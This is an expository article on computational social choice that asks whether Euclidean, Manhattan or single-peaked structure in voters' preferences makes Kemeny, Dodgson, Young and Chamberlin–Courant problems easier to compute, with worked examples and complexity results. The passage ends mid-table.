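# Does low-dimensional structure in voters' preferences make hard voting problems easier to compute?

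## Hard voting problems and what a restriction on preferences can change

Computational social choice, a field between economics and computer science, studies how much computation it takes to find an election's winner, choose a committee, or work out whether a voter would gain by voting dishonestly. For several voting rules that theorists admire, nobody has an algorithm that is fast on every election when voters may rank the candidates in any order. Voters' preferences usually have more structure than that. If candidates differ mainly on taxes and immigration, one can draw voters and candidates as points on a map with those two axes, and suppose that each voter prefers nearer candidates to farther ones. Does a map with few dimensions make the hard problems easier? Chen, Nöllenburg and colleagues (2022) end *Multidimensional Manhattan Preferences* by asking whether assuming d-Manhattan preferences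 (a map with d axes, and distance measured along a grid, as a taxi drives) can lower the complexity of hard social choice problems. One can ask the same about d-Euclidean preferences, where distance is measured in a straight line.

### Profiles, cycles and four voting rules

A profile is the list of n voters' rankings of m candidates. The majority margin of candidate a over candidate b is the number of voters who prefer a minus the number who prefer b. A Condorcet winner is a candidate with a positive margin over every other candidate.

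Some profiles have no such candidate. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, a survey by Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), starts with the classic example. Three voters rank three candidates: one as abc (a first, c last), one as bca and one as cab. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Each margin is 1, and the majority's preferences form a cycle although no single voter's do. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785.

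Voting rules differ in how they deal with such profiles. For example, seven voters produce a cycle if three have the ranking abc, two bca and two cab. Then a beats b and b beats c, each by 5 to 2, and c beats a by 4 to 3.

The Kemeny rule selects a ranking of all the candidates with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the voters. The ranking abc disagrees with two voters on a versus b, two on b versus c and four on a versus c, for a total of 8. The rankings bca and cab have 10 disagreements each, and the other three rankings have at least 11, so abc is the Kemeny ranking.

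Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed another rule in 1876. A candidate's Dodgson score is the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring candidates in the voters' rankings that would make the candidate a Condorcet winner, and the candidate with the lowest score wins. In the example, candidate a needs only one swap. If one bca voter swaps c and a, then a beats c by 4 to 3. The other two candidates need two swaps each, so a wins.

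H. Peyton Young's 1977 rule removes voters instead. A candidate's Young score is the smallest number of voters whose removal leaves the candidate beating or tying every rival. Removing one bca voter is enough for a, while b and c each need three removals. Finding the score is harder than this small example suggests, because removing a voter can help a candidate against one rival and hurt them against another. Caragiannis, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, in *Dodgson's Rule and Young's Rule*, give a six-voter election with the votes abcd, abcd, abdc, cadb, dbac and dbca. Candidate b loses to a by 4 to 2, so at least two voters have to go. Removing the first two brings b level with a, but b then loses to d by 3 to 1. Removing the first and fourth leaves b beating or tying every rival.

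The Chamberlin–Courant rule elects a committee of k candidates. Each voter cares only about the committee member she ranks highest. A common scoring method gives her 0 points if that member is her first choice, 1 if her second and 2 if her third, so lower scores are better. The utilitarian version of the rule minimises the total. With k = 2 and the seven voters above, {a, b} scores 2, because the two cab voters get their second choice and the rest get their first. {a, c} also scores 2, and {b, c} scores 3. The egalitarian version minimises the worst-off voter's score, which is 1 for all three committees.

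### What "hard" means

Computing every majority margin is easy. With 1,000 voters and 20 candidates, there are 190 pairs of candidates, so a computer makes 190,000 comparisons. The obvious method for the Kemeny rule scores every possible ranking. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings of 20 candidates, and adding one more candidate multiplies that number by 21.

Polynomial time is the usual formal line between the two situations. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below some fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such an algorithm can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is this candidate's Dodgson score at most 10?" belongs to NP because a list of at most ten exchanges proves a "yes", and anyone can check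 it by carrying out the exchanges and counting, though finding such a list may be harder than checking it.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, using what is called a reduction. A fast algorithm for one NP-hard problem would therefore give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. A problem that is NP-hard and also lies in NP is NP-complete. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to this one, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

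Nobody knows whether P equals NP. Fortnow, writing in December 2026, believes that they differ and does not expect to see a proof. Every statement that a voting problem is hard therefore depends on the unstated assumption that P ≠ NP.

A stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, was refuted in October 2026. It held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the same blog, that OpenAI had released an algorithm that beats this bound. The algorithm's running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so the meaning of NP-hardness is unchanged. Claims that a voting problem needs a particular exponential running time lose their support if their proofs assumed the hypothesis. The refutation has no practical effect.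 Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

Two larger classes come up often in this subject. One is Θ₂ᵖ, or "parallel access to NP". A problem is in Θ₂ᵖ if a computer can solve it in polynomial time after submitting a single batch of questions to an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers NP questions instantly. Finding a Dodgson winner is in this class. No candidate needs more than (m − 1)n exchanges, because that many will lift a candidate from the bottom to the top of every ranking. So the computer asks, for each candidate and each number up to (m − 1)n, whether the candidate's score is at most that number. In the seven-voter example, this makes 42 questions. The computer works out every score from the answers and picks the candidate with the lowest. A problem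 is Θ₂ᵖ-complete if it is in the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it.

The other class is the existential theory of the reals, written ∃R. It contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. One such problem is whether voters and candidates can be placed on a map so that each voter is closer, in straight-line distance, to the candidates they prefer. The unknowns are the coordinates, and "this voter is closer to a than to b" is an inequality between two squared distances. ∃R contains NP and may well be larger. A solution can require coordinates with too many digits to write out, and then there is no short list of numbers to check.

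### How hard the rules turned out to be

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won*, proved that it is NP-hard to determine whether a given candidate has won under Dodgson's rule or under Kemeny's. In *Voting and social choice*, Bartholdi describes a "delicious paradox" in which a politician's term could end before anyone establishes that the politician won. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick also suggested a class of "impracticality theorems", by which any voting scheme that is fair in a certain sense must sometimes require excessive computation.

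The 1989 paper left open the exact complexity of finding a Dodgson winner. Checking a bound on one candidate's Dodgson score is NP-complete, but finding the winner appears harder. A list of exchanges proves that candidate a's score is low, but showing that a wins also requires proving that no rival's score is lower, and nobody has a comparably short proof of that. *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 1997) proved that the winner problem is Θ₂ᵖ-complete. The problem is therefore not NP-complete unless NP = coNP, that is, unless "no" answers to NP questions always have short proofs too.

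Rothe, Spakowski and Vogel proved the same classification for Young elections in *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections* (2003), using the variant in which a candidate must beat every rival outright. Brandt and colleagues proved it in 2010 for Young's own version, which allows ties. According to *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems*, Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel proved it for Kemeny's rule in 2005. Finding a Chamberlin–Courant committee is also NP-hard when the committee size is part of the input.

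Computational hardness might also help protect elections from manipulation, as Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989). They presented a voting rule under which the winner is easy to compute, but finding a dishonest vote that benefits the voter is NP-complete, even if the voter knows all the other votes. Structured preferences would remove this protection if they made finding such a vote easy.

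All of these results concern the worst case. Caragiannis and colleagues describe a simple algorithm for Dodgson scores, by Homan and Hemaspaandra. It goes through the votes one at a time and moves the candidate up one place whenever the neighbour above is a rival the candidate is not yet beating. If the candidate ends up a Condorcet winner, the number of moves is provably the exact score. Otherwise, the algorithm marks the result as uncertain. When it is used to find the winner among m candidates, and n voters' rankings are drawn uniformly at random, the probability of an uncertain result for any candidate is below 2(m² − m)e^(−n/8m²). For 5 candidates and 5,000 voters, that is less than one in a billion. Real voters' rankings are not uniformly random, though, and the bound does not apply to other kinds of electorate. A guarantee based on a restriction on preferences instead covers every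 profile with the required structure.

### What happens when the inputs shrink

A preference domain is a set of profiles that share some structure. Restricting a voting problem to a domain means asking the same question about only the profiles in that domain. An algorithm that works on all profiles also works on these, so the restricted problem may be easier than the original but cannot be harder.

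A reduction proves that a voting problem is hard by turning instances of a known hard problem into elections. The 1989 proof for Dodgson's rule starts from exact cover by three-sets (given a collection of triples, can one choose some of them so that every item appears exactly once?) and constructs a profile of voters' preferences in which identifying the winner answers that question. The proof still applies under a restriction on preferences only if the profiles it constructs satisfy the restriction. If they don't, the complexity of the restricted problem is open again, and someone may find a fast algorithm or a new reduction whose profiles do satisfy it.

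In a single-peaked profile, the candidates can be ordered along a line so that each voter likes them less and less moving away from the voter's favourite in either direction. Such profiles have no majority cycles (Condorcet cycles), so a reduction that builds one cannot prove hardness for them. Caragiannis and colleagues credit Brandt and colleagues with showing that the Dodgson and Young winner problems, which are Θ₂ᵖ-complete in general, can be solved in polynomial time for single-peaked voters.

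Cycles can still occur in the plane. Suppose candidates a, b and c are at (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0), and three voters are at (4, 3), (0, 4) and (1, 0). The first voter is at grid distance 3 from a, 5 from b and 7 from c, so that voter's ranking is abc. The other two rank the candidates bca and cab, and straight-line distance gives the same three rankings. These rankings form the three-voter cycle, so any help that two dimensions provide must come from something other than the absence of cycles.

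A restriction on preferences can make one question easier while a closely related one stays hard. Suppose voters only sort candidates into those they approve of and those they don't. The candidate with the most approvals then beats or ties every rival, so finding Young's winner only requires counting approvals. But *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* (2018) shows that computing the Young score of a losing candidate is still NP-complete.

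According to Elkind and colleagues, the systematic search for preference domains that make hard voting problems easier to solve began with work by Walsh in 2007. Economists had already collected domains, such as single-peaked preferences, in which majority cycles don't occur and several impossibility theorems no longer hold. Computer scientists, who routinely look for special cases of hard problems that can be solved efficiently, tried the same domains and often found fast algorithms.

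### Three senses of "easier"

The most demanding sense is exact solution: a polynomial-time algorithm that returns the true winner, ranking or committee for every profile in the domain.

An approximation algorithm may return an answer that is slightly worse than the best, provided there is a guarantee on how much worse it can be. In the seven-voter example, the best ranking has 8 disagreements and bca has 10, so an algorithm that returned bca would be within a factor of 1.25 of the best. A problem can be NP-hard to solve exactly and still allow guarantees very close to 1, and a restriction on preferences may improve the achievable guarantee without making the problem easier to solve exactly. Approximation has a real drawback in elections, because a nearly optimal ranking can put a different candidate first, as bca does.

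Dominik Peters, in *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* (2016), expresses the general hope that low-dimensional structure can guide algorithms once it has been identified in the profile. Many algorithms need this structure as part of their input, either as the order of the candidates along the line or as an embedding, which gives the coordinates of every voter and candidate. On a line, a computer can recover both from the rankings in polynomial time. In two or more dimensions with straight-line distance, even deciding whether an embedding exists is believed to be harder than NP. In that setting, an algorithm that needs coordinates is useful mainly when they are available from another source, for instance when residents with known addresses vote on where to build a library. A problem that is NP-hard even with the embedding supplied is also NP-hard without it, because an algorithm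 that needs only the rankings could ignore the coordinates.

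## Euclidean and Manhattan preferences

### Three ways to measure distance

In an embedding, a voter prefers candidate a to candidate b exactly when the voter's point is closer to a's than to b's. A profile is d-Euclidean if it has an embedding in d dimensions with straight-line distance (ℓ₂, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate differences), and d-Manhattan if it has one with grid distance (ℓ₁, the sum of the absolute coordinate differences). A third distance, ℓ∞, is the largest absolute coordinate difference. Since rankings have no ties, no voter can be equally far from two candidates.

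The appropriate distance depends on what the axes stand for. Manhattan distance suits residents who walk to a library along a street grid. Elkind and colleagues point out that it also suits voters who add up their disagreements with a candidate over separate issues, while ℓ∞ suits pessimists who judge a candidate by the issue on which they disagree most. Websites that match voters to parties, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and Switzerland's Smartvote, typically use ℓ₁ when there are many dimensions and ℓ₂ when there are few, according to *Euclidean preferences in the plane under ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ norms* (Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová, 2022).

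The choice of distance measure can change a voter's ranking. For a voter at (0, 0), candidate a at (4, 4) and candidate b at (7, 0), the Euclidean distances are √32 ≈ 5.7 to a and 7 to b, so the voter prefers a. The Manhattan distances are 8 to a and 7 to b, so the voter prefers b. Under ℓ∞, the distances are 4 to a and 7 to b, so the voter prefers a.

In the plane, though, ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ allow the same profiles. The points at Manhattan distance 1 from a centre form a square standing on one corner, and the points at ℓ∞ distance 1 form a square lying on one side. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees and stretching it by √2 turns Manhattan distance into ℓ∞ distance. Up to a reflection, this replaces each point (x, y) by (x + y, x − y), and the larger of |x + y| and |x − y| equals |x| + |y|. In the example, the voter stays at (0, 0), a moves to (8, 0) and b moves to (7, 7). Their ℓ∞ distances from the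 voter are 8 and 7, the same as their Manhattan distances before the move.

This equivalence fails in three dimensions. Escoffier and colleagues proved this by counting how many different candidates can come last in some voter's ranking. Under Manhattan distance in the plane, suppose a voter's least favourite candidate lies to the north-east. The distance between them is the candidate's x + y minus the voter's x + y. The candidate with the largest x + y is at least as far away, so it must be the one in last place. The same argument works for the other three diagonal directions, so at most four candidates can come last. In d dimensions the limit is 2^d for Manhattan distance and 2d for ℓ∞. In three dimensions, eight candidates at the corners of a cube, with a voter at the corner opposite each of them, reach the Manhattan limit of eight (after small shifts to break ties). Only six candidates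 can come last under ℓ∞, so no ℓ∞ placement in three dimensions produces these rankings.

With straight-line distance, by contrast, any number of candidates can each be some voter's last choice, even in the plane. For example, if the candidates are at different points on a circle and each has a voter directly opposite on the circle, that voter ranks the candidate last.

### Bisectors

The bisector of two candidates is the set of points equally far from both. Voters on each side of it prefer the candidate on that side. With straight-line distance in the plane, the bisector is a straight line that crosses the segment between the two candidates at its midpoint and at right angles.

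A Manhattan bisector can take three shapes:

- If the candidates differ by different amounts in x and y, the bisector is a bent line. For candidates at (0, 0) and (6, 2), it comes straight up from below to (4, 0), runs diagonally to (2, 2), and continues straight up. The point (2, 5), for instance, is at distance 7 from both.
- If they differ by the same amount in x and y, the bisector widens into whole regions. For (0, 0) and (4, 4), it consists of the diagonal from (0, 4) to (4, 0), everything up and to the left of (0, 4), and everything down and to the right of (4, 0). A voter at (−3, 6) is at distance 9 from both candidates.
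- If they share a coordinate, the bisector is the same straight line as in the Euclidean plane.

The wide bisectors are inconvenient because no voter with strict preferences can be placed on one. Escoffier and colleagues showed that these bisectors never affect whether a profile fits, because one can always move the candidates slightly, without changing any voter's ranking, so that every bisector is a bent line.

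Once the candidates have positions, their bisectors cut the plane into regions, and all voters in a region have the same ranking. A profile fits if the candidates can be positioned so that each of its rankings has a region. Three candidates at the corners of a triangle have three straight bisectors, which meet at a point and form six regions, one for each possible ranking. With four candidates, at most 18 of the 24 rankings can have a region under straight-line distance, and at most 19 under Manhattan distance.

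Two bent bisectors can cross twice, which two different straight lines cannot do. Some profiles therefore fit the plane with Manhattan distance but not with straight-line distance. Escoffier and colleagues give an example with nine voters, but eight of them are enough to show this. The following placement works for those eight, with a at (0, 20), b at (12, 30), c at (5, 0) and d at (17, 10).

| Voter at | Distance to a | to b | to c | to d | Ranking |
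|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 5) | 25 | 27 | 10 | 12 | cdab |
| (12, 3) | 29 | 27 | 10 | 12 | cdba |
| (10, 7) | 23 | 25 | 12 | 10 | dcab |
| (12, 5) | 27 | 25 | 12 | 10 | dcba |
| (5, 25) | 10 | 12 | 25 | 27 | abcd |
| (7, 23) | 10 | 12 | 25 | 23 | abdc |
| (5, 27) | 12 | 10 | 27 | 29 | bacd |
| (7, 25) | 12 | 10 | 27 | 25 | badc |

The bisector of a and b crosses the bisector of c and d at (11, 5) and (6, 25). Each crossing has four voters around it.

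This is impossible with straight-line distance. The top four voters in the table hold all four combinations of opinions on a versus b and c versus d, so the two bisectors must cross, with one of these voters in each of the four sectors around the crossing. All four prefer c to a. The points closer to c than to a lie on one side of a straight line, so the crossing, which the four voters surround, must also be closer to c. But the bottom four voters surround the crossing too, and all of them prefer a to c, so the crossing would have to be closer to a, which is a contradiction.

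### Distance and order on a line

On a line, all three distances are the same. The bisector of two candidates is their midpoint, and each voter prefers the candidate on their side of it. Every 1-Euclidean profile is therefore single-crossing, which means that the voters can be ordered so that the preference between any two candidates switches at most once. It is also single-peaked, because for every k, a voter's k favourite candidates are consecutive on the line.

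The converse is false, as an example with three voters and six candidates shows (it follows an argument by Elkind and colleagues). Let the rankings be bcdeaf, dcbeaf and defcba. These are single-peaked with the candidates in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and single-crossing with the voters in the order given. No other order of the candidates works, apart from the reverse. Let a, b and so on also stand for the candidates' coordinates. The first voter prefers e to a and b to c, so their position lies between (a + e)/2 and (b + c)/2. Similarly, the second voter lies between (c + d)/2 and (a + f)/2, and the third between (b + f)/2 and (d + e)/2. The three lower limits add up to half the sum of all six coordinates, and so do the three upper limits. This is impossible because each lower limit has to be strictly smaller than its upper limit, so no positions on a line produce these rankings. No example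 of this kind exists with only two voters and six candidates, or with three voters and five candidates.

The same difference between order and distance appears in higher dimensions. A profile is d-dimensional single-peaked if there are d orderings of the candidates, one per axis, such that a voter always prefers b to c when b lies between c and the voter's favourite on every axis. Elkind and colleagues credit this version to Sui and co-authors. For small numbers of candidates, it is much less demanding than an embedding in d dimensions, although the two look related. With two axes, order four candidates as a, b, c, d on one and as b, a, d, c on the other. No candidate then lies between two others on both axes, so the definition rules out nothing and every four-candidate profile qualifies. Elkind and colleagues show that this happens with up to 2^(2^(d−1)) candidates, which is 16 in three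 dimensions and 256 in four.

An embedding does not obviously produce suitable orderings either. If candidates a, b and c are at (0, 0), (9, 1) and (10, 10), ordering them by either coordinate places b between a and c. A voter at (0, 9) likes a best, so single-peakedness would require b to come second. But the voter ranks c second, because c is about 10 away in a straight line and b about 12. Manhattan distance also puts c ahead of b. Different axes might make this profile single-peaked, but Elkind and colleagues do not know whether suitable axes exist for every d-Euclidean profile.

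### How many dimensions are enough

Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2004), in *Euclidean preferences*, proved that any profile of n voters and m candidates can be represented using straight-line distance in at most min(n, m − 1) dimensions, so two dimensions are enough for any profile with two voters or three candidates. A problem that is hard for some fixed number of voters is therefore equally hard for Euclidean preferences in that many dimensions.

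The bound of m − 1 comes from placing the candidates at the corners of a triangle, a tetrahedron or its higher-dimensional equivalent, so that each possible ranking matches the order of distances from some region of the space. The bound of n comes from giving each voter an axis. For example, if two voters have the rankings abcde and edcab, each candidate goes at the point (rank for voter 1, rank for voter 2), counting ranks from 0, so a is at (0, 3) and b is at (1, 4). Voter 1 goes far away at (−25, 0) and voter 2 at (0, −25). The distances from voter 1 to a, b, c, d and e are then about 25.2, 26.3, 27.1, 28.0 and 29, which matches voter 1's ranking. Each place down that ranking adds about 1 to the distance, while a candidate's rank for voter 2 only shifts it sideways as seen from voter 1, and even the largest shift, 4, adds only about 0.3.

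This does not work with Manhattan distance, where a sideways shift of 4 adds 4 to the distance however far away the candidate is. Voter 1 would be 30 from b and 29 from c, which is the wrong order. Chen and colleagues instead put voter i at −m on axis i and at 0 on all the others. Each candidate starts at the origin. If voter w ranks the candidate worst, at rank r, and another voter ranks it s places higher, the candidate moves s units along that other voter's axis, towards that voter. After doing this for every other voter, it moves along w's axis, away from w, until the absolute values of its coordinates add up to M + 2r, where M is a large constant such as nm.

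Each unit of movement towards a voter makes the distance 1 shorter, while a unit in any other direction makes it 1 longer. The distance from a voter to the candidate is therefore m + M + 2r − 2s. Since r − s is that voter's own rank for the candidate, the distance is m + M plus twice the rank. The other voters' opinions have cancelled out. For the same two voters, now at (−5, 0) and (0, −5), the construction with M = 10 gives these positions:

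| Candidate | Position | Distance from voter 1 | Distance from voter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (−3, 13) | 15 | 21 |
| b | (−3, 15) | 17 | 23 |
| c | (14, 0) | 19 | 19 |
| d | (14, −2) | 21 | 17 |
| e | (14, −4) | 23 | 15 |

Chen and colleagues also proved the m − 1 bound for Manhattan distance by placing one candidate at the origin and each of the others on its own axis.

Zeitlin and Coupette (2025), in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, extended the bound of min(n, m − 1) to a family of distances called the p-norms. A p-norm raises the coordinate differences to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root. Manhattan distance is the case p = 1, straight-line distance is p = 2, and ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows. Placing the voters far away still works for every p above 1, but the required distance grows exponentially in 1/(p − 1), which helps explain why Manhattan distance needed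 its own construction.

They also showed that any two voters fit in the plane under any norm. A norm is a way of measuring length in which the points at distance 1 from a centre may form any symmetric convex outline. Their proof fixes the two voters' positions and adds the candidates in voter 1's order of preference. Each new candidate goes on an outline around voter 1 that is larger than the previous ones but does not reach voter 2. Along that outline, the distance to voter 2 changes continuously from small to large, so some point on it gives the candidate the right place in voter 2's ranking. With three voters, a single point would have to satisfy two such conditions, and the proof no longer works. Zeitlin and Coupette conjecture that min(n, m − 1) dimensions are enough for every norm.

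For straight-line distance, the upper bound on the number of dimensions cannot be lowered by much. Bogomolnaia and Laslier proved that it is exact if voters may be indifferent between candidates. For strict rankings, some profiles with n voters and m candidates need at least min(n − 1, m − 1) dimensions, so the upper bound is exact when there are at least as many voters as candidates. With fewer voters than candidates, the two bounds differ by one. Some profiles with n voters and 2^n candidates need n dimensions, so the upper bound is also exact when there are at least that many candidates. Elkind and colleagues list the remaining cases as an open problem.

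### The smallest profiles that do not fit

For the line and the plane, researchers have worked out exactly how large a profile must be before it can fail to fit.

| Space | Smallest sizes at which some profile does not fit |
|---|---|
| Line | 3 voters and 3 candidates; 2 voters and 4 candidates |
| Plane, straight-line distance | 4 voters and 4 candidates; 3 voters and 8 candidates |
| Plane, Manhattan distance | 3 voters and 6 candidates; 4 voters and 5 candidates; 5 voters and 4 candidates |

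The Condorcet cycle abc, bca, cab is a three-voter example of preferences that cannot be represented on a line. A two-voter example is dabc and dcba. The voters' last choices, c and a, would have to be at the two ends of the line. Since each voter's top two candidates must be neighbours, d would have to be next to both a and c, which leaves no room for b.

The smallest straight-line counterexample with four voters is a longer cycle, abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. For three voters, Bogomolnaia and Laslier had a counterexample with eight candidates, but it was unclear whether a smaller one existed. In *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences*, Bulteau and Chen (2022) showed by computer that none does. Up to renaming, there are 12,693,241 profiles with three different rankings of seven candidates. For each one, their program placed the voters at random and added the candidates one at a time, each at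 a random point consistent with the rankings so far, restarting whenever it got stuck. It found an embedding for every profile.

Chen and colleagues did the same for Manhattan distance with an optimisation solver, which found embeddings for all 7,021 profiles with three voters and five candidates and all 1,771 with four voters and four candidates. They proved by hand that their counterexamples at the next sizes up cannot be embedded. The three-voter counterexample has the rankings abcdef, adfceb and febcad. If two voters agree on the order of three candidates and the third voter has the reverse order, the third voter cannot be inside the smallest upright rectangle that contains the other two. In this profile, that keeps every voter outside the rectangle of the other two. For example, the second and third voters rank f above e above b, and the first ranks b above e above f. But among a, b,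 c and f, all three voters rank c third and each ranks a different candidate last. Chen and colleagues show that this is possible only if one voter is inside the rectangle of the other two.

The proof for five voters and four candidates uses bisectors. In its last step, each of two different pairs of bisectors would have to cross twice, but with four candidates at most one pair can.

In the plane, neither the Euclidean nor the Manhattan domain contains the other. The cycle of four voters and four candidates is 2-Manhattan but not 2-Euclidean. The profile abcdef, adfceb, febcad is 2-Euclidean because it has only three voters and six candidates, but it is not 2-Manhattan. An algorithm that works for all profiles in one domain may therefore fail on some profiles in the other.

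## Why one dimension makes winners easy to compute

When voters' preferences fit on a line, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. This alone makes winners easy to compute under the Kemeny and Young rules, and it is the main reason they are easy to compute under Dodgson's rule. Algorithms for committee rules instead rely on the fact that a voter's favourite candidates are always next to each other on the line, which lets them fill the seats from left to right.

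Consider five candidates on a line, with a at 0, b at 3, c at 7, d at 12 and e at 14, and five voters at 1, 4, 8, 11 and 14. From left to right, the voters' rankings are abcde, bcade, cdbea, decba and edcba.

### The median voter

The median voter is the one at 8, whose favourite is c. This voter and the two further right form a majority, and all three prefer c to any candidate on its left, such as b. Their favourites are at c or to its right, so c is either their favourite or lies between b and their favourite. Single-peaked preferences therefore rank c above b. The same argument with left and right swapped shows that c beats d and e, so c is the Condorcet winner. Duncan Black published this result in 1948. It holds for any odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences, with the median taken after sorting them by their favourites.

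With an even number of voters, there are two middle voters. Their favourites, and all the candidates between those two, are weak Condorcet winners, which means they beat or tie every rival. Suppose candidates a, b, c, d and e lie in that order on a line, and six voters have the favourites a, a, b, d, d and e. The middle voters' favourites are b and d, so b, c and d are all weak Condorcet winners, although c is nobody's favourite.

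Majority preference is also transitive when the number of voters is odd, meaning that if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z. Suppose three candidates formed a cycle, and let y be the one between the other two on the line. No voter can rank y last among the three. One of the others, say x, beats y, and the remaining candidate z beats x. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so some voter prefers z to x and x to y. That voter ranks y last, which is impossible.

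To find the whole majority order, one can repeatedly remove the Condorcet winner and apply the median argument to the remaining candidates. In the example, removing c makes d the winner, then b, then e, which gives cdbea, the ranking of the voter at 8. Positions on a line make a profile single-crossing as well as single-peaked, and in a single-crossing profile with an odd number of voters, the median voter agrees with the majority on every pair. If the median voter prefers x to y, so does everyone on at least one side, since otherwise opinion on that pair would switch twice. In a profile that is only single-peaked, the majority order may not match any voter's ranking. Elkind and colleagues give the example of three voters with rankings abcd, bcda and cbad, where the majority order is bcad.

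### Kemeny and Young winners from pairwise counts

A Kemeny ranking disagrees with the fewest voters on a pair of candidates when it follows the majority on that pair, so a ranking that follows the majority on every pair is the best possible. When majority preference is transitive, the majority order is such a ranking. In the example, cdbea has 17 disagreements with the voters, and every other ranking has more. When majority preference has a cycle, no ranking can follow the majority on every pair. In the earlier seven-voter example (three abc, two bca, two cab), doing so would give 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 disagreements, but the best actual ranking has 8.

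For an odd number of single-peaked voters, a computer can find the Kemeny ranking by counting the votes in each pairwise contest and sorting the candidates by their number of wins. With an even number, candidates can tie. For example, four voters with the rankings bac, bac, cba and cba are single-peaked on the line a, b, c. All four prefer b to a, while c ties with both. Outright victories still never form a cycle, and every ranking that puts the winner above the loser for each of these victories is a Kemeny ranking. In this example, the Kemeny rankings are bac, bca and cba, with 4 disagreements each.

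Under Young's rule, a weak Condorcet winner needs no removals, so the Young winners on a line are exactly the weak Condorcet winners. Pairwise counts are again enough to find them. Brandt, Brill and colleagues (2015), in *Bypassing Combinatorial Protections*, applied the same reasoning to every rule that elects exactly the weak Condorcet winners whenever there are any. The variant of Young's rule in which a candidate must beat every rival outright is also easy to compute. When the number of voters is even, removing one leaves a single median voter, whose favourite wins.

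None of these calculations uses the order of the candidates along the line. It is enough that such an order exists.

A losing candidate's Young score is less straightforward to compute. In *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner*, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra compute it for single-crossing profiles by choosing which voters end up in the middle. For each voter who ranks the candidate first, their algorithm keeps as many other voters as possible with equal numbers on both sides. If that voter is fourth of eleven in the single-crossing order, it keeps seven voters and removes four. It also tries every pair of voters as the middle two, provided no rival is ahead of the candidate in both their rankings. The attempt that keeps the most voters gives the score.

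### Dodgson's rule and ties

Dodgson's rule counts the swaps a candidate needs to beat every rival outright. With an odd number of voters on a line, the Condorcet winner needs no swaps and wins. With an even number, there may be no Condorcet winner, and weak Condorcet winners can have different scores. In the four-voter example, Young's rule elects both b and c, but Dodgson's rule elects only b. Candidate b needs one swap, to gain a vote over c, while c needs two, to gain one vote over b and one over a.

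For single-peaked profiles, the algorithm that Brandt and colleagues found for Dodgson winners relies on two facts, according to Elkind and colleagues: a Dodgson winner is always a weak Condorcet winner, and the cheapest way to make one a Condorcet winner never has to change more than two voters' rankings. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra later found a formula that gives the score of every candidate, including the losers. Let N(x, p) be the number of voters who prefer x to p, and let H be (n − 1)/2, rounded down, which is the most voters that can prefer a rival to p if p is to win that contest. Then

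Dodgson score of p = sum over all rivals x of max(0, N(x, p) − H).

The score can't be lower than this, because each swap gains p one vote against one rival. It could be higher if some swaps were wasted on rivals that p already beats. An example by Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra has candidates a, b, c, d and p, in that order on the line, and 101 voters, so H = 50.

| Number of voters | Candidates ranked above p | Votes in which p moves to the top | Swaps |
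|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a, b, c, d | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | b, c, d | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | c, d | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | d | 20 | 20 |
| 11 | none | 0 | 0 |

At the start, 10 voters prefer a to p, 60 prefer b, 70 prefer c and 90 prefer d. The formula gives 0 + 10 + 20 + 40 = 70, which matches the number of swaps in the table. After these swaps, exactly 50 voters prefer each of b, c and d to p.

No swap is wasted when rankings are single-peaked. A voter who prefers a candidate on p's left to p also prefers everyone between the two to p, and ranks everyone on p's right below p. On each side, the rivals nearest to p are therefore ahead of it in at least as many rankings as those further out. If p needs votes over b, it needs at least as many over c and d, which lie between b and p, so moving p past all three in one ranking gains it a needed vote over each.

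In single-crossing profiles, a candidate may need more swaps than the number of votes it must gain. Suppose two voters rank the candidates abpc and two rank them acpb. To beat every other candidate, p must gain three votes over a and one each over b and c, five in total. But p can pass a only after passing b or c, so gaining three votes over a takes six swaps, and p's Dodgson score is 6.

Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra nevertheless proved that finding the winner is easy for single-crossing profiles. Moving a weak Condorcet winner p to the top of the two middle voters' rankings makes p beat everyone, and this takes one swap for each rival that p ties with. Any candidate q who is not a weak Condorcet winner loses to some p who is. To beat everyone, q must gain at least two votes against p and at least one against each candidate p ties with, so q's score is higher than p's. The Dodgson winners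 are therefore the weak Condorcet winners with the fewest ties. In 2022, Elkind and colleagues still listed computing the other candidates' scores as an open problem.

### Filling a committee from left to right

Majority contests don't determine the best committee. The table below gives the Chamberlin–Courant points in the five-voter example, from 0 for a first choice to 4 for a last choice.

| Voter at | Ranking | a | b | c | d | e |
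|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abcde | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
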